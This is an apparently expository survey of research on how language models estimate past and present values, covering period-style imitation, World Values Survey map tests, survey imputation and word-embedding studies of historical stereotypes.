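GPT-6 Astra is very good at period style. When it writes as if in 1884, the classifier usually dates its prose to within four years of that. Yet when Underwood and colleagues read such answers, they found that models tended to exaggerate the differences between old prose and present-day norms. In the models' imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels would not, and women can become excessively pious.

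This dialogue is a caricature, and its piety could mislead a student about past values by suggesting that nineteenth-century women talked about little but religion. The researchers noticed the pattern while reading but did not count how often it happened, so nobody knows how common it is or whether it affects men less.

*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o inserted archaic letters into 59% of files when transcribing eighteenth-century Russian books. These errors were easy to identify because the correct text was on the page. To measure exaggerated piety in models' dialogue, researchers would need to know how pious such fictional characters usually were, perhaps by comparing the dialogue with a large sample from novels of the same kind and decade.

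The date classifier can't detect this sort of exaggeration, and even a model trained only on old text can be vague about its period. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (Res Obscura, 2026), the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 instances of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. When he asked 70 instances about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, surprisingly often from London, and worked in occupations such as physician and journalist.

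*Chronologic* has a similar slant. It relies mostly on published writing, which disproportionately records elite experience, and two-thirds of its questions concern the years after 1880. The paper says that a model claiming to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test. It also leaves Anthropic's models out of the results, since a Claude judge might favour them. The post-trained Talkie may have had a little of the same advantage, because its developers used Claude to judge its answers during training (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

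### Writing in a voice and judging in it

In *Chronologic*, models produce one passage at a time, so it can't show whether a model would keep to the period's view if challenged. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five invented types. For each, they collected statements that are false today but that the person would probably have believed, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

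They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its readings so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 exchanges in character made it play its roles very convincingly, but moved the probe's readings for the period's false beliefs only 0.05 towards true. When the researchers had the model state one of these beliefs and then asked if it was sure, it stood by the belief 14% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised that to 62% and moved the readings by 0.12.

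Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also tested mostly factual claims, and a model's answers on moral questions might hold up better or worse under challenge than its answers about light. Still, a model that writes a good paragraph in the voice of 1914 may answer the next question from a different point of view, which is a problem for anyone interviewing it about its values.

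Moral judgements are hard to check directly. Yakura and colleagues point out that researchers can check a model of a whole era, such as Talkie, only against aggregate sources such as period polls, and only on questions that pollsters asked. The oldest Gallup questions they drew on date from 1936, several years after Talkie's training text ends. Polls also survey the public, whereas Talkie learned from published writers. A disagreement between Talkie and a poll could mean that Talkie is wrong about 1930, that opinion changed before the poll, or that writers and the public never agreed.

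### Reading old weather reports

Researchers can compare a model's weather ratings with independent numbers from many centuries. In Creanga and Dinu's German weather test, which used a scale from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted least towards warmth, at 0.13 points per century, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted most, at 0.34. Creanga and Dinu attribute the drift to a present-day assumption that the world has warmed.

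That explanation fits the results poorly. A model that applied today's climate to every century would rate passages from all of them too warm by a similar amount, producing no trend. All six models rated passages from the 1500s, 1600s and 1700s too cold on average, and five of the six rated those from 1800 to 1949 too warm. For 1950 to 2000, when knowledge of global warming ought to matter most, the errors shifted back towards cold in every model.

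The early errors could come from a different present-day habit, that of comparing each month with today's warmer normal rather than the local historical baseline that the historians' scale uses. A model that did this would rate an ordinary month in the 1500s as cold, but this would not explain why the models rated the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries too warm. Perhaps the models expect old weather to be cold and more recent weather to be warm, and exaggerate the contrast, which would be closer to caricature than to modernising error.

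Repeating the test without explicit dates left the trend almost unchanged, but that does not rule out this kind of guessing about the period. The old spelling remained, and Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that two-digit years and the distinctive format of later statistical reports did too. Another test with the old passages in modern spelling and the later ones in old spelling would help, provided the weather they describe stayed the same.

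The samples also differ before and after 1900. For the earlier centuries, Creanga and Dinu chose equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm passages, 300 in all. For the twentieth century, they reused 402 passages without balancing them. If these included more very cold months, a model that avoids extreme ratings would appear to have a warm bias. Gemini does avoid them, and rarely rates a passage as low as −1 unless it mentions something like frost, ice or snow. But the drift also appears within the balanced sample, so unequal sampling can't fully explain it. In that sample, Gemini's average error rose from −0.33 in the 1500s to +0.60 in 1850–1899, and the other five models' errors moved in the same direction.

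Gemini's drift is small for any one passage, but over five centuries it adds up to about 1.7 points, enough to mislead someone comparing the 1500s with the 1900s. An ordinary accuracy check could miss this drift. Gemini's ratings correlated with the historians' about as well as those of a simple word-count method (0.32 for both), though Gemini's average error was almost twice as large.

If models drifted in the same way when rating old texts for attitudes such as approval of working wives, a historian could find a steady change that never happened. We don't know whether they do, because no comparable set of attitude ratings covering several centuries has been found. Repeated surveys such as the World Values Survey provide independent figures, but only for recent decades.

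## Tests of the values models assign to past and present populations

Repeated surveys are the best available check on a model's estimate of what people value. Pollsters ask a new sample of the public the same question every few years and record the answers at the time, so hindsight can't affect them. Surveys also include people who never published anything, and show how divided opinion was.

Surveys don't go back far. The Roper Center's archive of American polls starts in 1935, the US General Social Survey in 1972, and the World Values Survey in 1981. Surveys also disagree with one another. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) compared General Social Survey results with other organisations' polls that appeared to ask the same question in the same year. The share of positive answers differed by 11 percentage points on average. Some of the questions may be poorly matched, because they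 were paired by software. Still, a model that misses a single poll by five points is not necessarily wrong about the public.

### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey has questioned people around the world about politics, religion, family and morals in seven waves. The latest wave covered 66 countries and regions, with about 1,000 or more respondents in most. Researchers often reduce a country's answers to a position on a two-axis map named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

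The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country is more traditional if its people consider God important, take pride in their nation, want more respect for authority, reject abortion, and would rather teach children obedience and faith than independence and perseverance. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression. A country scores higher on it if its people are happy, trust others, sign petitions, accept homosexuality, and care more about free speech and a say in government than about order and prices.

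Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used this map to test whether language models know how national values have changed. They calculated a country's position on each axis as

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the country's average answer on item $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that item among all respondents. The sign $s_j$ is +1 or −1, so that a higher score always means more secular or more self-expressive. The first axis has eight items and the second has five, though some countries lack a few of them.

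If a country's average rating of homosexuality rises from 3 to 5 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and nothing else changes, the country moves 0.12 units towards self-expression, because the item's standard deviation is 3.21. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

The averaging can hide changes. A country that became more accepting of homosexuality and less trusting might not move at all.

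### Where models place countries now

Daryani and colleagues chose 40 countries where the survey had been conducted at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, giving 134 combinations of country and wave. They asked four models to estimate the distribution of a population's answers to each question. One version of the prompt gave both the country and the year of a survey, such as "adults living in Argentina in 2017". Another gave only the country, and a third said only "a population of adults". The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the estimates, and converted the averages into map positions with the same formula.

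When the prompt named neither country nor year, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.153 and 0.238 units. The table shows these errors and the main results on bias and change.

| Model | Error against latest survey | Bias towards self-expression | Years behind latest survey | Share of real movement, ten steady countries | Timing signal |
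|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 0.000 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.043 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 0.085 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.118 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.003 |

The models place most countries fairly accurately, but some of the errors are large. The average error across the four models was only 0.09 units for Iran but 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also had some of the five largest errors. These places produce a lot of text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to fully explain the errors.

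Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT placed them slightly too far towards tradition, by about 0.05 units, and Qwen placed them 0.07 units too far towards secular values.

The third column of figures is based on the survey of each country that most resembled the model's answer when the prompt gave no year. On average, that survey was 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one. The models' biases don't fit well with the explanation that the models are out of date. Most countries moved towards the secular and self-expression ends of the map during these decades, so an outdated model should place them too far towards the opposite ends. Qwen erred towards the secular and self-expression ends, yet an earlier survey was the closest match for about 42% of countries.

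The lag is partly a product of the measurement. A model's answer can match the latest survey or an older one, but no newer one exists, so even errors with no consistent direction will produce an average lag. Claude's answers were closest to the latest survey for 36% of countries, only slightly more than the 30% or so expected from picking one of each country's surveys at random.

Models appear more up to date when results are averaged over many questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with the last three waves on 75 shared questions and found the closest agreement with the most recent wave. Daryani and colleagues found the same when they averaged distances over all the countries that had moved. The models' picture therefore seems roughly current, but too imprecise to date reliably for a single country.

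### How far models move a country

To measure change, Daryani and colleagues drew one arrow on the map from a country's first surveyed position to its last, and another between the positions a model gave for the same two years. The cosine of the angle between the arrows measures agreement in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Median cosines ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, so the models usually had the broad direction right.

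However, the models understated how far countries had moved. For the ten countries that had changed steadily in one direction, including Germany, Turkey, Brazil and Thailand, the models' shifts were typically between 0.45 and 0.68 times as large as the real ones. Across all 36 countries that had clearly moved, the shortfall was smaller and statistically significant only for Claude and GPT.

The other four countries had barely changed, and for these the models overestimated the change instead. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus moved a median of 0.097 units between their first and last surveys, while the models' estimates moved by 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the models' estimates reflected how much countries usually change, applied too uniformly.

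Most countries drifted in the same direction, so a model could score well on direction without having learned anything about a particular country's history. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether models had the timing right. Suppose a country became more self-expressive between 2005 and 2012 and more secular between 2012 and 2017. If a model reproduces both changes in that order, swapping them in its results should worsen the match with the surveys. If the swap makes no difference, the model has learned only the general drift.

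Let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be a country's real step between two consecutive surveys and $\mathbf{m}_i$ the model's step for the same years. The timing signal is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{m}_i,\mathbf{s}_i)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{m}_{\pi(i)},\mathbf{s}_i)$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the model's steps. Gemini's average cosine was 0.404 in the right order and 0.281 when shuffled, a signal of 0.123. Claude's signal was just large enough to be distinguishable from zero, while GPT's and Qwen's were not. Qwen moved countries the furthest and had almost no sense of when they moved.

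This test is weak for the 26 countries with three surveys, because three surveys give only two steps, which can only be swapped. For the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals rose to 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT, while Qwen's stayed close to zero. Some models' answers therefore contain some information about when countries changed, though less than a reader might assume.

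Including the year of the latest survey in the prompt hardly affected a model's accuracy for that year. The average improvement ranged from −0.005 to 0.009 units. A model's answers about a country presumably reflect the recent past even when no date is given, so this result doesn't show that dates have little effect in general.

### Zimbabwe turns back

Six countries reversed direction during the period. Zimbabwe's path was the longest of the six, at 0.49 units across the surveys of 2001, 2012 and 2020. That is more than the average country's distance from the centre of the map. The path turned by 146° at the 2012 survey, where 0° would mean continuing straight ahead and 180° going straight back. Comparing only the 2001 and 2020 results would miss more than half of the movement.

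When the prompts named these three years, the path of GPT's estimates for Zimbabwe turned by 59°, Qwen's by 36° and Gemini's by 33°, so all three showed the country moving in roughly the same direction throughout. Claude's path turned by 150°, which is almost exactly right, but it was only 0.09 units long, less than a fifth of the length of the real path. Claude's estimates therefore showed hardly any change in Zimbabwean values over two decades.

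Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120° at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. They tested four models on six countries, and the models reproduced the reversal in 4 of the 24 cases: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Japan's reversal was one of the milder ones, and its turn of 129° only just met the researchers' standard for inclusion.

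Even these successes may be partly luck. Two steps in random directions would form a turn of at least 120° a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases. The models' steps formed such a turn in seven. Their steps weren't random, since they tended to follow the general drift, but a sharp turn alone is poor evidence that a model has learned a country's history.

### The same question in two different years

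Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested each question separately, so changes could not cancel out as they can on the map. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, using the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair contains one country's answers to one question in an earlier and a later year. Six models estimated the response percentages for both years.

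The researchers measured the difference between two sets of answers with a normalised Wasserstein distance. It can be thought of as the average distance that respondents would have to shift along the answer scale to turn one set into the other, with 1 as the maximum. For a question with $K$ evenly spaced answers,

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left|F_p(j)-F_q(j)\right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people choosing answer $j$ or an earlier one. In Bangladesh, for example, the share who thought army rule was a very or fairly good way to govern rose from about 7% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Adding up the differences over the four possible answers gives a distance of 0.25, which Saha and colleagues class as a very strong shift.

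GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the six models, came within 0.10 of the survey in both years for 80% of the pairs in which opinion was stable, but for only 20% of those with a very strong shift. When the models predicted any change after such a shift, it was typically 26% to 40% of the real change. They also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the stable pairs. Both kinds of error also appeared on the map.

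For the larger changes, models got the direction right in 94% of cases on questions about family, but in only about half on questions about democracy and social inequality. This may be because family attitudes became more liberal in many countries, so a model could often guess correctly by assuming that values become more liberal over time. That assumption would not help it predict the growing support for army rule in Bangladesh.

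Models were also more accurate about large changes in opinion in Western countries. On World Values Survey questions where opinion had changed greatly, they were accurate for both years in 35% of cases in the West and 16% in the Middle East and North Africa, although they did equally well in the two regions when opinion was stable. A benchmark that tested only one year could miss this regional difference.

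### Filling in the missing years of American opinion

Models do much better if they can learn from survey answers directly. Kim and Lee trained models on the answers 68,846 Americans gave to 3,699 General Social Survey questions between 1972 and 2021. Most of the questions were asked in only one or two years, and Kim and Lee wanted to estimate how the public would have answered them in the other years.

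Their system uses a language model, Alpaca-7B, only to turn the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller network combines this list with numbers for the respondent and the year, which it learns from the survey data, and predicts whether the respondent would agree. The researchers then weight the predictions to represent the whole population.

The researchers tested the system by hiding all the answers to a question from a given year and having it estimate the result. About 74% of the estimates were within five points of the true figure. One question, on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, appeared in the survey only from 2006 to 2018, and the system estimated support back to 1972. Its estimates closely followed 16 polls by other organisations between 1992 and 2015. There were no matching polls before 1992, so the estimates for the first twenty years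 remain unchecked. The system also estimated support in 2019 for busing Black and white children to integrated schools, a question the survey had dropped after 1996, and its estimate was close to the result of a 2019 Gallup poll.

This success is weak evidence of what language models learn from ordinary text. Accuracy hardly fell when Kim and Lee scrambled the numbers representing the year, but fell a lot when they scrambled those representing the respondents. The system seems to work mainly because it has the same people's answers on other subjects from the time. Someone interviewed in 1985 left dozens of answers from that year, which are unusually good contemporaneous evidence. For questions the survey had never asked, the system had no earlier answers to build on, and only 17.5% of its estimates were within five points.

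### Whether models understate past prejudice

The distances in *ChronoCulture* measure the size of a model's error but not its direction, so they can't show whether the model makes people seem too tolerant or too intolerant. The figures that Daryani and colleagues report for individual questions give some indication of direction. On the ten-point scale, the models' estimates of how acceptable people found homosexuality averaged 4.32, compared with 3.58 among survey respondents. For abortion, the averages were 4.14 and 3.23. The model and survey averages may not cover exactly the same countries and years, so these gaps are rough, but both suggest that models understate disapproval.

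Post-training could contribute to this. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how people and models rate descriptions of invented individuals who differ in characteristics such as gender and race. The human participants rated trans men and women significantly lower than other men. Some base models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, did the same. But most models, especially those trained to follow instructions, rated trans people more positively. If this tendency carries over to questions about earlier populations, a model could understate past prejudice even if its training corpus described it accurately.

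The wording of the prompt also affects the answers a model gives. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tests a model that answers as a series of simulated Americans. For surveys from both 2020 and 2024, rewording the questions brought the model's answers on racial diversity and gay marriage closer to those of real respondents and reduced their tilt towards the socially desirable response. Rewording did not help on income inequality, gun regulation or health insurance, and the test covered only eight questions and one model.

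On balance, the evidence suggests that models understate past prejudice, but all of it concerns the past few decades. For the 1950s, models might instead overstate it, because people tend to exaggerate how conservative the past was and models may have learned this from them.

### Several causes would produce the same errors

Modernising error could explain why models underestimate how much countries' values changed. If later writing pulls a model's estimate for 2001 towards the present, the estimated change between 2001 and 2020 shrinks. Smoothing could explain why models miss reversals, since a writer who remembers a steady trend will leave them out. These tests provide little direct support for either explanation, and some of the results count against them.

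A model's estimates for both years should usually resemble the newer survey if modernising error is the main cause, and the older survey if outdated sources are. Saha and colleagues found that both estimates were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had changed. Both were closer to the newer survey in 41% to 45% of these pairs and to the older one in 38% to 42%. Modernising error might explain the slight lean towards the newer survey, but it can't explain the many pairs where both estimates were closer to the older one. The two causes could also affect different questions, which would make the totals look balanced.

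Smoothing straightens uneven trends but doesn't change steady ones, so it can't explain why models showed only about half as much change as they should have in the ten countries that changed steadily.

A lack of information alone could explain both errors. Someone who knows that Zimbabwe's values changed, but not how much or in which direction, will make the smallest error on average by guessing little change. A model trained to predict text accurately might do something similar. Its estimates would then show too little movement and few reversals even if its training text was not distorted.

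A model might also have one fixed picture of each country and use it for every year. This would fit the many cases where models gave identical percentages for two different years. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) suggests that training data probably blends attitudes from many years. In the mixture account, a model will keep drawing on the same blend unless the prompt favours text from a particular date. The fixed picture needn't be an exaggerated stereotype. Models that exaggerated national stereotypes should place countries too far apart on the map, and mostly they didn't. Claude placed them too close together, with only 65% of the real spread between traditional and secular countries.

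Finally, the models may have learned more than the prompts brought out. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have information about a country's past that it doesn't use when given only a year. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that models with the same training agreed more with Chinese respondents when the prompt named the country, included five examples of real survey results, and was written in Chinese. Average agreement rose from 0.812 to 0.877, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

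Hindsight is a less likely cause of errors about the period these tests cover than of errors about earlier times. People were already writing on the web in 2001, so a modern corpus probably contains a good deal of text about that year written at the time. Retrospective distortion should be stronger for 1951 or 1901, because later writers produced a much larger share of the available text about those years. A model's errors about 2001 are a reason to doubt its account of 1901, but they don't show that later writers caused those errors.

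### How to tell the causes apart

The most direct test would be to train copies of one base model on different text about the same population and years. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024) provides part of the method. The researchers collected posts by 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020 and trained a separate add-on to a small Llama model on each week's posts. They then asked every version the same mood questions that the polling company YouGov had asked the public. For several emotions, the models' answers rose and fell with the poll results. Because the base model and the questions stayed the same, the researchers could attribute differences between weeks to the posts.

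To test what models learn about past values, researchers could train one copy of a model on newspapers and letters written in the 1980s, a second on histories, memoirs and web pages about the 1980s written since 2000, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. They would then ask all three about attitudes in the 1980s and compare the answers with polls from that decade. They would have to remove poll results from the first two sets of text and match the subjects covered, since a history of the civil rights movement and a local newspaper differ in subject as well as date.

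If later accounts cause the errors, the copy trained on them should err in the same direction as those accounts, and the copy trained on older text should not. If the model lacks information, either kind of relevant text should help. If the wording of the prompt causes the errors, all three copies should improve when researchers change the prompt, for instance by having the model continue an interview instead of stating percentages. Every copy would need the same post-training.

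Models may have memorised published polls, so the choice of questions also matters. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) avoids this problem for present populations by using 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after developers had trained all the models. Nobody can run a new poll of 1985, but archives may still hold results that never went online, which researchers could use instead.

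Comparing existing models is easier but less conclusive because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, they all differ from a period-only model in more than their cutoff date.

A cheaper test could use questions on which people are known to misremember the past. Researchers could give models the poll questions from Mastroianni and Dana's study and check whether the models overstate change on the same questions as people did. In most of the surveys described here, models understated change, so a match is far from certain. Including cases such as Martin Luther King Jr.'s ratings, which fell before they rose, would also be useful. If models made the same mistakes as the public even after researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, that would be fairly good evidence that the models had learned a distorted memory from what people write. It wouldn't be proof, because models and people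 might separately rely on the same simple guess about how societies change.

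## Measuring past values from dated texts

There are no polls from 1900 to check a model's claims about American attitudes that year, but many books and newspapers survive. Researchers can measure attitudes in these texts directly instead of asking a chatbot to describe the period. They sort a corpus by publication date, apply the same calculation to each decade's text, and compare the results. A recent blog post about 1900 can't change the figure for 1900 because it isn't in that decade's text.

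### Counting words

The simplest method is to list words that stand for a value and calculate their share of each year's text. In 2013 the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that words associated with individualism, such as "self", had become more common in books over the previous two centuries.

Word counts are easy to reproduce, but they don't show what writers thought of the thing they named. A sermon praising obedience and a pamphlet attacking it both raise the count for "obedience". Counts also depend on which kinds of books are in the corpus. Marten Scheffer and colleagues found in 2021 that words linked to rationality, such as "determine" and "analysis", became more common in English books after 1850, while words like "feel" and "hope" became rarer. The trend has reversed in recent decades. People may have come to value reason more, but academics also use "analysis" often, so the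 rise could partly be due to a larger share of academic books in the corpus.

### Words as lists of numbers

Word embeddings represent each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers until they are good at predicting which other words appear nearby. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* describes typical settings of 300 numbers per word and a window of four words on either side. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors.

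A vector can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar they are:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. As with the countries' vectors on the World Values Survey map, the result lies between −1 and 1. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* equates −1 with opposite meaning, but this is misleading in practice because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors are usually fairly similar.

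To measure how strongly a decade's writers linked a trait $w$ to a group, researchers average its cosine with every label $g$ in a list $G$ of words for that group, and subtract the same average for a comparison group $H$:

$$A(w)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\cos(w,g)-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\cos(w,h)$$

Suppose each word's vector had only two numbers, and that in text from the 1900s "competent" is (1, 0), "man" is (0.8, 0.6) and "woman" is (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosines with "competent" are 0.8 for "man" and 0.6 for "woman". The association of competence with women relative to men is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.20. If the two cosines in text from the 1990s are 0.75 and 0.70, the association is −0.05, a quarter of its earlier size.

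Real associations are much weaker. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) reports a cosine similarity of 0.02 between "competent" and words for men, and −0.04 between "competent" and words for women.

Researchers train the word vectors for each decade separately, so the axes are arbitrary and a vector from the 1900s can't be compared directly with one from the 1990s. The angles between vectors from the same decade don't depend on the axes, so some researchers compute the associations between words within each decade and then compare those associations across decades. Others rotate the vectors from different decades to align their axes.

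### A century of stereotypes and the census

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) studied American stereotypes with nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The text came from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), a smaller collection with a balanced mix of genres. They used distances instead of cosines:

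$$\text{bias}=\sum_{w\in M}\left(\|w-v_1\|-\|w-v_2\|\right)$$

Here $M$ is a list of occupations or adjectives, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the average vectors of the words for men and for women. A positive score means the list is closer to the words for women. In the two-number example, "competent" is 0.63 from "man" and 0.89 from "woman", so its score is −0.26. Scores based on distances and on cosines usually correlate above 0.95, so the choice between them hardly matters.

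Garg and colleagues checked the scores against the US census. In vectors trained on recent Google News articles, the share of women in an occupation explained about half of the variation in its score ($r^2 = 0.499$). The correlation was weaker in the historical text, with an $r^2$ as low as 0.123 in some decades, but the relationship between share and score changed little from decade to decade. A single line fitted to all the decades explained 24% of the variation, and adding a separate term for each decade raised this only to 30%. A given score therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of women whether the text dates from 1910 or 1990.

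The census recorded women's employment rather than beliefs about it, and Goldin found that even this record was imperfect. A writer who mentions mostly female nurses may simply be describing who works in hospitals. For present-day texts, there is good evidence that the vectors also reflect beliefs. When people rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, their ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores, compared with 45% for actual employment.

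Evidence of this kind is thinner for the past. Ratings of 230 adjectives from 1977 and 1990 predicted the scores for those decades only weakly, with an $r^2$ of about 0.1 in the worse case. Surveys in 1933, 1951 and 1969 asked Princeton students which traits they associated with Chinese people. The answers accounted for 15% of the variation in the scores, and changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the scores changed. These surveys begin only two years before the oldest polls, so the scores for 1910 have been validated for jobs but not for attitudes.

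The main finding about gender is that the adjectives associated with women changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other two neighbouring decades. Adjectives for competence, such as "logical", gradually became more associated with women from 1960 onwards, but adjectives for appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but was not in the top hundred by 1990.

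The researchers used 20 common surnames, rather than group labels, to represent Asian Americans. The adjectives most closely associated with these names included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990. The association between the names and words for outsiders weakened steadily except around the Second World War. The method could not cover Black Americans, a serious gap in a history of American prejudice, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

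### From stereotypes to moral judgements

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used similar vectors to estimate whether writers treated a subject as a moral matter, whether they approved of it, and on what grounds. They started with lists of words that psychologists had already sorted into moral categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. For each decade they averaged the vectors in each category $c$ to get a centre $\bar{s}_c$, and then measured how close a new word $q$ was to it:

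$$p(c\mid q)\propto e^{-\|q-\bar{s}_c\|}$$

They applied this to Google Books from 1800 to 1999. "Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved well into vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved the other way, from subversion towards fairness.

Some writers in 1800 defended slavery and others condemned it. Because a word gets only one vector per decade, this fierce disagreement can make "slavery" look neutral, so the word's starting position doesn't show that people were indifferent. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) presents a follow-up method that identifies which texts drive a change, which would help to separate the two sides.

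When Xie and colleagues hid one of the sorted words and used the method to classify it as a virtue or a vice, the result was correct 89% of the time on average across the decades. This shows that the lists are internally consistent in old text, but not that readers in 1810 would have drawn up the same ones. Xie and colleagues had only modern data on people's judgements for comparison. Their scores correlated at 0.43 with present-day ratings of how pleasant 12,293 words are, and scores from 1990s text visibly matched a 2013 Pew survey on eight moral topics.

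The measuring method can thus introduce hindsight even if all the text is old. It will miss any quality that people admired in 1810 but that no modern psychologist thought to list.

### Two hundred years of group stereotypes

Charlesworth and colleagues measured how strongly each of 14 groups, including men, women, rich, poor, Black and Irish people, was associated with about 600 traits and 14,000 other words in every decade from 1800 to 1999. They did not choose the stereotypes in advance. They used the English part of Google Books, about 850 billion words.

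The content of the stereotypes changed quickly. On average, only 34% of a group's top ten traits were still in its top ten a decade later. The stereotypes changed much less in how flattering they were, and nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in this over the two centuries. "Helpless" was the top trait for poor people in every decade.

This conflicts with the surveys of Princeton students, who became far less willing to endorse negative stereotypes. In 1933, 75% of them called Black Americans lazy, compared with 11% in the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that students learned not to admit to such views, while books still carried them. Charlesworth told Kellogg Insight that a society can appear to make progress while hidden messages persist.

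The researchers list a less interesting explanation as a limitation. A book from 1980 may describe how people in 1800 saw women, and a reprint puts an old text in a new decade. Both make later decades look more old-fashioned than they were, so the method may understate change. This distortion runs almost entirely in one direction, because a history written in 1980 can affect the estimate for the 1980s but not the one for 1800.

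Charlesworth and colleagues also measured how similarly books portrayed white and Black people by correlating the traits associated with each group. The correlation fell from 0.60 in 1800 to 0.42 in 1900, then rose to 0.73 in 1990. The portrayals grew less similar during the nineteenth century and more similar during the twentieth, a reversal that comparing only the first and last figures would hide.

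All three studies use vectors that William Hamilton and colleagues released in 2016, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if each had started from different text.

### When the word changes

A vector describes a word, and a word can take on a new meaning while attitudes stay the same. In Xie and colleagues' results, "gay" has no moral significance until the modern period. The word came to mean homosexual only in the 1930s, so this result is not evidence of what people in 1900 thought of homosexuality. "Propaganda" moved further towards vice than any other word they report, probably in part because the word became an insult.

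Words with two meanings cause similar problems. "Patient" appears among the top traits for fat people in 1950 and 1990, but Charlesworth and colleagues think it refers to medical patients. In their other tests, changes in a word's meaning did not fully account for its changing association with a group.

Common words also tend to end up near positive ones, so a group could seem to gain approval only because people wrote about it more often.

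### One copy of every book

The medical patients point to a larger problem with Google Books. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) describes it as a library with one copy of each book, in which a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody read. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, so "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" in the corpus's English fiction for most of the Second World War.

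The mix of books also changed, with scientific writing taking up a growing part of the corpus during the twentieth century. Pechenick and colleagues compared the 1950s with the 1980s and found that parentheses, which academics use for citations, contributed most to the difference. "Figure" with a capital letter overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Even the fiction collection was full of medical terms in its first version, and the researchers recommend using only the second version or correcting for the bias otherwise.

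If scientists write about women differently from novelists, the average portrayal of women in a corpus will change as the share of scientific writing grows, even if neither group changes its views. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated their analysis on COHA, which keeps the balance of genres steady, and found similar results overall, though the growing similarity between groups was less consistent. The growing share of scientific writing is therefore unlikely to have produced their main findings.

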